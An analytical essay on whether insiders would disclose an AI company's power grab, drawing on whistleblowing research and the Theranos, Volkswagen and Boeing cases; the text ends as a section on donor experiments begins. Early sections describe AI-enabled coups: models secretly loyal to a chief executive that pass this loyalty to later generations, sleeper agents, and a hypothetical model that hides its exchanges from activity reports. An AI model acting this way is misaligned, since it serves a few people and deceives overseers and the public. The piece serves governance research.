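# Diffuse future harm and identifiable victims as motives for insiders to disclose an AI company power grab

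## The question: disclosure when the harm is abstract

Insider disclosure, or whistleblowing, happens when a member of an organisation reveals its wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. People who write about corporate scandals often say that the insider spoke up because they could picture the patients or passengers the company was putting at risk. Psychologists have a related idea, the identifiable victim effect, which is the claimed tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical victims. An identified victim is a particular person already determined to be the one harmed, whether or not anyone gives a name or photograph. A statistical victim is a person who will be harmed but whom nobody can yet pick out.

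This explanation would fit badly with a kind of wrongdoing that worries some AI governance researchers, in which the leaders of an AI company use its systems to take control of a country. The harm would fall on the public at large, and most of it would come later. An employee who noticed the preparations might have nobody in particular to feel sorry for, and the question is whether she would still disclose them.

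### What counts as disclosure

The usual definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence*, by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (1985). They define it as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2025) still quotes this as the standard definition.

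Several details of the definition matter for an AI company. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice herself, so a chief executive who shuts down a crooked project is not blowing the whistle. She may stay anonymous, and she may hold a job, such as internal auditor, that obliges her to report. The practice need not be illegal. Near and Miceli take "legitimate" from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation acts legitimately when its members and the wider society accept its authority to act that way. Their example of a practice that lost legitimacy is making employees buy the firm's products, which was once common but which employees came to refuse. An employee who merely dislikes a lawful policy and suggests a better one is not a whistleblower.

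Fischer and Gollwitzer point out that most researchers would count a disclosure as whistleblowing even if someone made it for selfish reasons or out of malice. They add that in a survey of 1,000 whistleblowers, the wrongdoing harmed other people in 81% of the cases. So there usually were victims, but we can't tell from this figure whether the whistleblowers acted because of them or had any particular person in mind.

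Scholars have disagreed about whether internal reports count as whistleblowing. Some reserved the word for reports that leave the organisation, while Near and Miceli preferred to include internal ones until someone had evidence that the two differ. Fischer and Gollwitzer separate internal channels (management, a compliance department) from external ones (authorities, the media), and they report as a robust finding that the vast majority of whistleblowers raise the matter internally before they go public. For a power grab, it helps to distinguish internal reports, reports to regulators, and public disclosure.

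If the suspects ran the company, an internal report would go to the people it accuses, unless the board or some other body could act without them. A regulator needs a rule to enforce, and there may not be one. Journalists need no such rule, but colleagues are most likely to see going to the press as a betrayal. Internal reporting, which most whistleblowers try first, is therefore probably the weakest route in this case, and someone who would happily have written to the compliance department might never go to a regulator or journalist.

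### How a few people could seize power with AI

A power grab here means an attempt by a few people to gain control over a society without its consent. The fullest account of how AI could make one possible is by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They consider heads of state, military officials and company leaders, but only company leaders are relevant here. They focus on AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, which in April 2025 they described as far beyond existing systems. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

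They identify three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly obeys one person, while a human workforce would have had some regard for the law or its own conscience. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system has a hidden disposition built into it to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. The third is exclusive access, where a handful of people can use capabilities that nobody else has or knows about.

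The three reinforce each other. In the sequence that Davidson and colleagues consider most worrying for companies, a chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that answer only to him, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, until armies and ministries buy systems that have it. The idea has some technical basis, because researchers had already trained "sleeper agent" models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears. Davidson and colleagues, however, called the deception of that time basic and easy to discover. Exclusive access could also let the leaders hack the military's autonomous systems, or use AI to design and build a force of their own quickly and secretly.

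A power grab that relies on AI systems needs fewer people to cooperate, which leaves fewer who could refuse or disclose it. A dictator today depends on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, any of whom can refuse an order or leak it. Someone building a private army would need many people for a long time, and outsiders would notice. Davidson and colleagues argue that, with AI, a project could develop autonomous weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle.

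Suppose that *n* people know enough to disclose, and that each does so independently with probability *p*. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each person has a 2% chance of disclosing, that is about 87% for a hundred people and about 10% for five. If the harm moves people less and each person's chance drops to 1%, those chances fall to about 63% and 5%. These numbers are invented, and colleagues do not really decide independently, but a large workforce can still partly make up for a weak motive in a way that a tiny circle cannot.

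Timing is also a problem. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because training took a great deal of technical work by people. They expect that protection to fade as AI takes over AI research. They also think the most likely offenders would begin by wanting a more moderate amount of power. Together, these views suggest that most potential whistleblowers are around when there is the least wrongdoing to see, and perhaps before there is any plan to expose.

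### The pessimistic argument

The case for expecting silence from insiders goes through five premises.

1. Insiders in known cases of corporate wrongdoing spoke because they could picture the victims.
2. Victims whom people can picture move them more than victims whom they cannot.
3. This holds for reporting wrongdoing, and not only for giving money.
4. A power grab offers no victim to picture.
5. No other motive makes up the difference.

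Therefore insiders are less likely to disclose a power grab than to disclose the sort of corporate wrongdoing that earlier whistleblowers exposed.

The conclusion is comparative, so disclosure of a power grab could still be likely in absolute terms, depending on how readily people disclose anything and how many of them know about it.

The premises can fail separately. Premise 1 is a historical claim about the motives of a few people, who mostly described those motives afterwards. If it is false, the corporate cases give no special reason for pessimism, even if pictured victims do move people in the laboratory. Premises 2 and 3 are general claims about psychology, and evidence about giving may not apply to reporting, because a donor gives up only some money, while a whistleblower accuses people she knows and may lose her job. Judging a crime falls somewhere between the two. People judge a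 crime to be more severe when its victim is identifiable, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2010), but they can judge a crime harshly without being willing to report it.

"Picture" is also ambiguous. In premise 1 it seems to mean that the insider vividly imagined what would happen to somebody. Experiments on identifiable victims usually vary whether a particular person has already been picked out. Either can easily occur without the other. An engineer at a car company can vividly imagine a crash without knowing who will be in the car, and an accountant can read ten thousand names on a list without imagining a single face. If the insiders in known cases were vividly imagining statistical victims, research on identified victims supports the argument less than it appears to. Premise 4 is also harder to defend, because an engineer can vividly imagine life after a coup.

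Premise 5 carries the most weight, and it is the one people are most likely to assume without noticing. Near and Miceli give a useful way to see what it involves. They borrow expectancy theory from research on motivation at work, on which a person's push to act depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is and on how much she wants or dreads it. Simplified to two outcomes, this comes to

push to disclose = (chance that disclosure stops the wrongdoing × value of stopping it) − (chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation).

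The first four premises bear on only one of these four quantities, the value of stopping the wrongdoing. Sympathy for a victim is only one source of that value, since a person can also want to stop something because it is unfair, because it is a betrayal, or because it makes her furious. The other quantities may well have more influence. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, in which about 80% of respondents named the prospect that reporting would have an effect as one of the two most important motivating factors. About 40% named protection from retaliation. These are stated motives, and they come from civil servants rather than AI engineers, but they suggest that an insider who cares a great deal about stopping a coup might still keep quiet because she thinks nobody could stop it. That would also be a reason for pessimism, but it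 is unrelated to whether the harm has identifiable victims.

### Seven ways for harm to be abstract

"Abstract" covers several things that happen to go together in a power grab. At least seven are worth separating:

- nobody can yet pick out the victims;
- there are many of them;
- the harm is spread thinly, so that each person bears a small share;
- it lies far off in time;
- it may never happen;
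- it damages institutions, such as courts and elections, and not people's bodies;
- the discloser is herself one of the victims.

In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones argued that people's moral decisions depend on the issue itself as well as on their character or their employer. He called the strength of the moral demand an issue makes its moral intensity. *The Role of Moral Intensity in Moral Judgments* (Morris and McDonald, 2013) sets out his six components. Magnitude of consequences is the total harm done to victims. In an example from *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, an act that injures 1,000 people has a greater magnitude than one that injures 10. Social consensus is the level of agreement that the act is good or evil. Probability of effect is the likelihood that the act will occur and will have the expected consequences. Temporal immediacy is the length of time between the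 act and its consequences. Proximity is how far the person deciding can identify with those affected. Concentration of effect is how far the costs or benefits fall on only a few people.

| Feature of a power grab | Nearest component in Jones's model | Expected effect on moral intensity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can pick out the victims | None; proximity comes closest | Unclear, perhaps lower |
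| Many victims | Magnitude of consequences | Higher |
| Harm spread thinly | Concentration of effect | Lower |
| Harm far off in time | Temporal immediacy | Lower |
| Harm uncertain | Probability of effect | Lower |
| Harm to institutions, not bodies | None | Unclear |
| Discloser among the victims | Proximity | Higher |

The fit is imperfect. No component covers whether a victim is identified, which is what the pessimistic argument is mostly about. Proximity concerns whether the insider can identify *with* the victims, and she can do that with a crowd of strangers who resemble her. Nor does any component distinguish harm to institutions from harm to bodies. Morris and McDonald do mention Collins, who took from the law a ranking that puts physical harm as worst, then economic, then psychological. Damage to a constitution has no obvious place in that ranking, although a coup could lead to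 all three kinds of harm.

Jones's model also includes social consensus, which is not on the list of features. In a power grab, the degree of consensus depends on the act. Hardly anyone in a democracy would defend a coup by a chief executive, but far fewer people would agree that it is wrong for him to ask for an unrestricted version of his own company's model. That request is the sort of thing an insider might see.

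Jones expected the components to act together but gave no rule for measuring their combined effect. That is a serious gap here, because three features of a power grab lower moral intensity and two raise it, so the net effect is unclear without weights. The closest thing to weights comes from Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, who sorted 125 empirical papers and found a consistent positive link with ethical decision-making for only two components, magnitude of consequences and social consensus. The link was moderate for immediacy, concentration and probability, and weak for proximity. If that ordering carries over, it slightly weakens the pessimist's case, because a coup scores high on both of the best-supported components, the size of the harm and agreement that it is wrong.

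I would not rely heavily on this evidence, and neither should a critic of the pessimist. Most of those papers are about business ethics in general. *Ethical Decision-Making in the Domain of Whistle-Blowing*, a study of people who observe misconduct, found only mixed support for Jones's model. The components that predicted whether observers judged an act unethical differed from those that predicted whether they intended to report it. Jones also treated moral intensity as a property of the issue, whereas Morris and McDonald argue that what matters is how the person deciding perceives it. An engineer who finds an odd pattern in a log file does not perceive the magnitude of a coup.

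### One case, changed one feature at a time

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company investigates why a new model failed a routine test. She finds that it refuses certain requests from everyone except the chief executive's office, and that its activity reports leave those exchanges out. Nobody on her team trained it to do this, and she suspects it has a secret loyalty.

In a version where the harm is as concrete as possible, a hospital already uses the model to prepare doses of medicine. Tomorrow the hidden disposition will cause the model to prepare a fatal dose for one patient, a journalist who has been investigating the chief executive. The engineer has seen the journalist's name. Each variation changes one feature of this case and keeps the others the same.

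- The fatal dose will go to one of tomorrow's patients, and nothing settles which one until the morning. One person still dies, tomorrow, for certain. Only the identified victim has gone, and a statistical victim has taken her place.
- The engineer sees a thousand names, and all thousand people will die. The harm is a thousand times larger, and the victims are as identified as before.
- A thousand named patients each lose about two weeks of life, which adds up to roughly the forty years that the journalist would have lost. Thinness cannot change alone, since the total harm is the number of victims multiplied by each one's share. Holding the total fixed while the number rises is the closest one can get.
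- The engineer knows the journalist's name, but the model will not act for ten years.
- The model will act tomorrow only if the chief executive sends a signal. The engineer thinks there is one chance in ten that he will.
- The model works in a court registry and not in a hospital. Tomorrow it will lose the papers in the journalist's lawsuit. Her health is safe, but she can no longer get a hearing.
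- The name in the record is the engineer's own. If she reports it, she is also defending herself, and by Near and Miceli's definition she is still a whistleblower.

I suspect most readers feel a pull to act in all of these versions, and that the ten-year delay and the one-in-ten chance weaken it most, partly because they leave time to wait for better evidence. This is only intuition about a made-up story.

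In the power grab, all seven features change together. The hidden disposition might not take effect for years, if it ever does, and everyone in the country, including the engineer, would lose a say in how they are governed. So if insiders stayed silent, we could not tell from their silence alone which feature was responsible, and the remedy depends on which it was. Describing in detail what would happen to particular people might help if the trouble is that nobody can pick out a victim, but it would do little good if the trouble is uncertainty. In that case, audits that turn a suspicion into a finding would do more.

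The case also gives some reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that a power grab offers no victim to picture. Davidson and colleagues warn that the concentration of power after a coup could lead to atrocities, and a person can imagine the future victims. The scheme has also already wronged people the engineer may know by name, such as the colleague who signed off the safety test in good faith or the auditor whom the company misled. They have suffered a much smaller wrong than the public would, and it is an open question whether loyalty to a deceived colleague could move someone to expose a coup. Still, "no victim" is too strong, because only the major victims are not yet identified.

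The list leaves out a difference in how much the engineer knows. In the hospital version she knows what the model will do, but in the real case she has a strange pattern with several possible innocent explanations, such as a debugging account or a privacy rule for senior staff. The first decision in Near and Miceli's account of whistleblowing is whether the activity is wrong, and they expect more people to conclude that it is when the evidence is unambiguous. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) reports a survey of nearly 8,600 employees, in which those who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it when they had convincing evidence and when it was serious. An engineer who knows that a named patient will get a fatal dose has both, but one with a strange log file may have neither. She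 might say nothing for that reason alone, however much she would care about a coup if she were sure that one was under way.

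## Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing: what insiders could picture and who spoke

Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument is that insiders spoke because they could picture the victims. Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing are good tests of this premise because prosecutors or legislators gathered detailed evidence on each, and the victims differ. Theranos sold blood tests to individual patients, Volkswagen's cars polluted air that everyone breathes, and 346 people died in two crashes of Boeing aircraft. If the premise is right, the insiders who spoke should have had victims in mind beforehand, and this should help explain why they spoke when they did.

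### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The company's own machines were unreliable. *Former Theranos lab worker details concerns* (O'Brien) reports that Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, testified at Holmes's fraud trial in 2021 that the devices failed quality checks and that Theranos manipulated data so that they would pass.

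Cheung joined Theranos out of college and worked there for six months in 2013 and 2014, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company's blood tests*. She worked with real customers' blood, so she could know whose sample she was handling. But the machine was unreliable, and she generally had no way of telling which results were wrong or who would get a wrong diagnosis. In the terms of the identifiable victim research, the people harmed were still statistical victims, even though the people at risk were particular individuals.

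She first complained inside the company. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, colleagues, managers, a top executive and a board member all rebuffed her. She then quit because she was "uncomfortable" with how Theranos processed patient samples, as she told the jury in testimony covered by Bloomberg's *Theranos Whistle-Blower Tells of Being 'Star-Struck' by Holmes*. This discomfort fits premise 1 well as a reason for leaving, but it explains less well why she reported Theranos to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates clinical laboratories, because she did not do so until 2015, more than a year after she left.

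The patients were there throughout, so something else must explain the timing. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, wrote in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Theranos's lawyers sent Cheung a threatening letter that summer, while he was investigating. His inquiries may have persuaded her that somebody would finally listen, and the letter may have made her angry. Either would have given her a motive in addition to concern for patients.

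Tyler Shultz worked at Theranos at about the same time, and his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on its board. By Carreyrou's account, he had seen an experiment with stored blood samples, 66 of which came from people known to have syphilis. The machines detected 65% of those on one run and 80% on another, while the company reported 95%. Shultz then wrote to New York State's health department under a false name. He asked about proficiency testing, in which regulators check a laboratory's accuracy by sending it samples to analyse, because he believed Theranos was cheating on it. He also emailed Holmes, got a scornful reply from the company's president, and resigned. His evidence was mostly a detection rate and a broken rule. He surely understood what a missed syphilis infection would mean for someone, but his complaint to the regulator was about cheating.

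The best match for premise 1 is Adam Rosendorff, who directed Theranos's laboratory from 2013 until late 2014. Doctors complained to him about individual patients whose test results made no sense. He testified that he left because the company seemed to care more about publicity and fundraising than about patient care, and that he later talked to Carreyrou because he felt morally obliged to alert the public. Even he cited the public rather than particular patients, but it's hard to believe that the individual complaints played no part.

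The patients most people associate with the case testified in 2021, years after the insiders had decided what to do. Brittany Gould, who had already had several miscarriages, said Theranos's results wrongly indicated she was losing another pregnancy. Erin Tompkins said a test wrongly suggested she had HIV. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the patient charges it considered. The patient charges gave prosecutors a reason to ask every laboratory witness about patients, which probably made patients more prominent in the insiders' public accounts than they would have been in a trial about investors alone.

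Theranos sent doctors corrected reports for an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 voided results, according to the laboratory news service Dark Daily, which also quotes the CMS finding of "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Everyone in the laboratory dealt with the same patients as Cheung, but very few of them reported the wrong results to anyone outside.

### Volkswagen

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software, called a defeat device, that recognised the standard driving pattern of a government emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides could be 35 times the legal limit. These pollutants damage the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The details of the fraud come from the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its 2017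 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. About 585,000 cars had the software.

The victims of Volkswagen's emissions cheating are statistical, since even after the fact no doctor could attribute a particular patient's illness or death to a Volkswagen. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimated that the excess pollution from about 482,000 of the American cars up to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths, or about one for every 8,000 cars, with a plausible range from 10 to 150. *Public Health Impacts of Excess NOx Emissions from Volkswagen Diesel Passenger Vehicles in Germany* (Chossière et al., 2017) put the toll across Europe at about 1,200 for the larger number of affected cars sold in Germany. The California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* describes the harm to Californians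 in thousands of tons of nitrogen oxide.

In May 2006, however, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the software existed only to beat the test and could not be used in the American cars in that form. That autumn, lower-level engineers, backed by their supervisors, objected to the software as improper and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

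Engineers raised the issue again in 2012, when parts of the exhaust system began to fail. They suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which the hardware could not withstand for long. Two senior supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain this. The company's fix was to have the software also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen on a test rig. Some employees worried about extending the cheat and asked their superiors to decide, and a supervisor approved it in April 2013.

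So these engineers objected inside the company without being able to name a victim. The statement of facts describes their 2006 objection as one about propriety and gives little more about their reasons. By 2014, the harm people discussed internally was harm to Volkswagen. A presentation that April set out the fines per vehicle that American regulators might impose if they discovered the device.

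Outside researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions after the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on real roads. Two of the three cars tested were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the permitted level. The ICCT's John German says in University of Michigan LSA's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen* that the group sent its results to Volkswagen and to US and California regulators in May 2014. Volkswagen issued a supposed fix that December, but the California Air Resources Board found in May 2015 that the recalled cars were still over the limit.

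There may have been an earlier tip. Mary Nichols, who headed the Californian board, told the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche that European Union officials had told the ICCT about possible cheating, according to *EU officials were VW whistleblowers* (2015). The magazine also reported that a Volkswagen supplier had told the European Commission about it as early as 2011 and that the Commission failed to act. Neither the officials nor the supplier would be whistleblowers on the usual definition, since they were not part of Volkswagen.

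Journalists have also reported that a Volkswagen employee confessed to the Californians in August 2015, and the statement of facts supports this. According to the statement, an employee told the board's staff on about 19 August that some cars treated their emissions differently on the road and on the test rig. He did so against direct instructions, as senior supervisors had approved a script for the meeting that continued the concealment. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) identifies him as Stuart Johnson, citing a book by the New York Times journalist Jack Ewing. Alberto Ayala, the Californian official who spoke with Johnson, confirmed to Ewing that Johnson was the first to tell the board about the device.

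Accounts differ on where the disclosure happened and who heard it. The statement of facts places it in El Monte, near Los Angeles, while Ewing's *Inside VW's campaign of trickery* says that Johnson told Ayala on 18 August at a conference in Pacific Grove, several hundred kilometres up the coast. Insurance Journal's *How Regulators Caught Volkswagen's Diesel Deception* (2015) says that a Volkswagen representative told a federal official at Pacific Grove, minutes before the official was due to speak. These may be confused versions of one conversation, or Volkswagen staff may have made the same admission more than once that week. The differences cast little doubt on the main point, that an employee told California the truth in August 2015 before his company had agreed to.

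Johnson's reason is unknown. Ewing, a journalist, got the feeling from the documents that Johnson "always felt queasy about the whole situation", but Johnson's lawyer declined Ewing's request for comment. Exposure may also have looked close, because regulators had been asking increasingly specific questions for more than a year and were threatening not to certify the 2016 models. Volkswagen formally admitted the device about two weeks later. A person who expects the truth to come out soon may tell it out of conscience or for self-protection, and probably for both reasons.

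Other employees spoke after the scandal broke. Fortune (2015) passed on a report, from unnamed sources, that a worker had gone straight to the new chief executive, Matthias Müller, prompting further revelations. A data-centre worker in Michigan alleged that Volkswagen had fired him for trying to stop it deleting evidence relevant to the American investigation, according to Fortune's *Whistleblower Sues VW After Being Fired Over Data Deletion Row* (2016). If this is true, he took a risk to protect an investigation, and it's hard to see whom he could have pictured as the victim.

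Volkswagen therefore doesn't fit premise 1, since neither the engineers' objections nor Johnson's disclosure has any known connection to a pictured victim. But this is only limited evidence against the pessimist, because the objections of 2006 stayed inside the company and the cheating lasted about nine years before an employee is known to have told a regulator. The abstractness of the harm may help explain that silence, but people at Volkswagen also had more ordinary reasons to keep quiet. Many of them had worked on the device and could expect prosecution, and after regulators learned the truth, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, partly to protect themselves.

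### Boeing

Boeing is the most useful of the three cases because one insider put his fears in a dated record before anyone had died. Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that builds the 737, and had previously spent 30 years in the US Navy, where he commanded a squadron. *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (Pierson, 2019), his written testimony to Congress, describes a factory that was short of parts and skilled workers but still trying to raise its output. Planned overtime more than doubled, crews did jobs out of order, and recorded quality problems rose by over 30%.

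On 9 June 2018 Pierson went over the heads of several managers and emailed Scott Campbell, the executive in charge of the 737, asking him to stop the production line until the workers had caught up. He warned that Boeing might be building hazards into the aircraft, and that for the first time he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". When they met in July, Pierson said he had seen the military shut down operations over lesser safety problems. Campbell replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired on 1 August, as he had already planned.

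He pictured his own relatives, but they stood in for whoever happened to be on board, and he had no reason to think that they in particular would be on a defective plane. He also wrote of risks to the "flying public". In June 2018 the victims were as statistical as Volkswagen's, but he could still imagine them vividly.

On 29 October 2018 a new 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. There were now identified victims, but Pierson took his concerns to Boeing rather than to a regulator, and spent weeks telephoning its communications office. After another MAX made an emergency landing in Iran in December, he wrote to the chief executive and then talked to the company's lawyers, one of whom told him that Boeing's data gave no sign of safety problems built into the aircraft. A few days later, on 19 February 2019, he wrote to the board. On 10 March an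 Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Two days later Pierson told the board that he would contact the federal accident investigators and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers.

| Date | What had happened | What Pierson did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June–July 2018 | No crash; quality problems rising | Warned the head of the 737 programme |
| December 2018 – February 2019 | 189 people dead | Wrote to the chief executive, the lawyers and the board |
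| March 2019 | A further 157 people dead | Went to the regulators |

The deaths in the middle column probably helped push him to the bolder steps in the right-hand column, and he wrote of feeling more urgency after the emergency landing. But the reason he gave for finally going outside the company was that he had concluded Boeing would not act on its own. By then he had exhausted the internal channels, and he might have reached the regulators that spring even without a second crash. The second crash also gave him better evidence, because another new aircraft from the same factory had failed within months of delivery.

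In written testimony to the Senate, Pierson (2024) recalled dozens of relatives holding pictures of the dead at the House hearing of December 2019. By then he had already been pressing his case for a year and a half.

Pierson's theory of the crashes has not won official support. A flight-control system called MCAS, acting on a faulty sensor reading, pushed the nose of each aircraft down until the pilots lost control. Boeing said that no investigating authority had linked conditions at the factory to the accidents, according to Engineering News' *Retired Boeing manager will testify on 737 Max production fears*. Pierson replied in his testimony that nobody had asked why new sensors failed. Premise 1 doesn't depend on who is right, because Pierson acted on what he believed.

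Other people at Boeing had similar concerns and kept them private. In January 2020 the company released internal messages in which employees mocked the 737 MAX and its flight simulators. In one exchange from 2018, an employee asked a colleague whether he would put his family on an aircraft flown by MAX simulator-trained pilots, and said he would not. Pierson wrote almost the same thing about his own family that year, but he sent it to Campbell, an executive who could stop the line, while these employees wrote to each other. The ability to picture a victim can't explain why Pierson went to an executive and they did not.

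Fear may have discouraged some Boeing employees from speaking up. In a November 2016 staff survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a letter by DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House inquiry into the MAX. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) later wrote that Boeing did too little to deter retaliation against employees who speak up.

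Several people had reported quality problems before the crashes or independently of them. John Barnett, who had worked at Boeing for 32 years, filed a complaint in 2017 alleging that the company had retaliated against him for raising quality lapses. Santiago Paredes spent 12 years as an inspector at Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that makes the 737's fuselage, and quit because he worried that defects he knew about would cause a crash. He later gave evidence, anonymously at first, in a shareholders' lawsuit against Spirit. He was following a colleague, Josh Dean, who had reported badly drilled holes in a part of the fuselage. According to Malone's *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, Paredes reminded himself that he was doing it for "the safety of thousands of people who fly in these planes", a plain statement of concern for statistical victims.

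### The door plug and the rush of reports

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. From that day until the end of May, the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing (about 26 a month), compared with 11 in all of 2023 (roughly one a month), according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024).

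Reports inside the company rose too. Submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel, were up more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 over the same months of 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). For the full year they were up 220%, according to its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). If the 2023 reports came in evenly through the year, submissions ran at about six times the 2023 rate in January and February and at somewhat over two and a half times that rate for the rest of the year.

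This is the only evidence from the three companies that counts reports rather than describing individuals. If identified victims were the main trigger, it's odd that employees made 11 reports in 2023, after 346 people had died in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and 126 after an accident that killed no one. The pessimist could argue that the evidence supports him, because employees came forward after a frightening accident happened to particular people and everyone saw the pictures. However, most of the problems they reported can hardly have begun that January, and employees already knew about them, or could have, in the years when only the 346 deaths made the danger vivid.

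There are at least two other explanations. One is that employees thought a report was much more likely to lead to action after the accident, because Congress, the press and the FAA were suddenly watching Boeing. In Near and Miceli's expectancy account, that belief strengthens the motive to disclose even if the insider cares no more about passengers than before. The other is that reporting became easier and more respectable. Boeing credits its own efforts to encourage use of Speak Up. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, made sure that all Boeing employees received details of the agency's safety hotline, according to Fox Business' *One year after Boeing's door plug crisis, more work is needed*. Whitaker (2024), in *FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture*, also urged anyone with safety concerns to use the hotline, but that appeal came in September, too late to explain the 126.

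The reports in these totals also varied in quality, and nobody has published how many of the 126 proved correct. The FAA received 728 aircraft-safety complaints from across the industry from 2020 on, and Malone found that only 8.5% led to a finding of a violation. Whistleblowers had little chance of being heard even when the agency was asking for their help. Sam Mohawk, an inspector at Renton, complained through Speak Up that the factory was losing track of substandard parts. His lawyer says Boeing passed the complaint to the managers Mohawk had accused. Boeing says it investigated and found no evidence that anyone had put defective parts on aircraft.

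### Why famous cases cannot show what made people speak

Premise 1 fits Theranos best, mainly because of Rosendorff and, with reservations about timing, Cheung. It doesn't fit Volkswagen, and it fits Boeing only if "picture" means vividly imagining what could happen to someone, because Pierson and Paredes spoke on behalf of passengers nobody could yet identify.

There is a deeper difficulty, which would remain even if all three had fitted perfectly. Writers choose these cases because somebody spoke. Suppose that nine out of ten whistleblowers say they pictured a victim. Whether that picture made them speak depends on how many of their silent colleagues pictured one too. By Bayes' rule,

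The odds of picturing a victim among insiders who spoke, divided by the same odds among everyone who knew, equal the chance of speaking for those who picture a victim divided by the chance for those who don't.

The left-hand side needs two numbers, and case studies supply at most one of them. With invented figures:

| Whistleblowers who pictured a victim | Everyone who knew who pictured a victim | How much more likely picturing makes speaking |
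| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 90% | No difference |
| 90% | 95% | About half as likely |

All three rows would produce the same newspaper profiles. A reader who sees only the whistleblowers finds nine out of ten of them talking about patients or passengers, and concludes that concern for those people led them to speak. Even a high ratio would not prove this, since people who think vividly about victims may also be braver or better placed to see the evidence.

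The evidence about colleagues who stayed silent suggests that the middle row is closer to the truth than the top one. Other laboratory staff at Theranos worked on the same patients' blood as Cheung. By Pierson's account, many people at Renton shared his worries and said so in public and in private. Before he retired, he gave several colleagues his emails with Campbell, hoping they would follow the matter up. Those colleagues knew what he knew, but he doesn't mention any of them taking it further. The employees who joked about the MAX simulators had imagined their own families on board.

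Whistleblowers who exposed harm to recognisable people are probably also over-represented among those the public has heard of, because a scandal with a frightened pregnant woman in it makes a better book than one about falsified test data. The insiders' own explanations are selective too, because they gave them afterwards, often under oath and to lawyers or politicians who wanted to hear about victims. Pierson's email of June 2018 is better evidence than most of this testimony because he wrote it before he knew the outcome.

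A better test compares people who saw the same wrongdoing and made different choices. Miceli and Near's survey of federal employees did this for the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the wrongdoing, but not for whether people could picture a victim. At the three companies, many of those who went outside the company had already left or were leaving. Cheung had quit before she wrote to CMS, and Rosendorff before he talked to the press. Pierson was retired when he contacted the regulators, and Paredes had moved his family out of Wichita. Former employees are still at risk, as Cheung's letter from the lawyers shows, but the company can no longer fire them. This pattern calls for the same caution as the one about pictured victims, since plenty of people left all three companies and never spoke out.

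## The identifiable victim effect and its failed replications

The main evidence for premise 2, the claim that victims people can picture move them more than victims they cannot, comes from experiments on donors. Experimenters can randomly assign donors, though not insiders, a victim to picture. They ask some people to help a particular person and others to help someone unknown, then compare what each group gives.

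The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1968 contrasted the death of a particular person with a statistical death. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, quote his remark that a particular death evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", most of which disappears when the death is statistical. Their example is Jessica McClure, whose family received over $700,000 from the public after she fell into a well in Texas as a child. They point out that the same money, spent on preventive care, might have saved hundreds of children.

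Jessica's story has the same weakness as the stories of famous whistleblowers. Hardly anyone hears about the appeals for identified children that raised almost nothing, so we can't use her case to estimate how much identifying a victim usually increases donations.

### The experiments behind the effect

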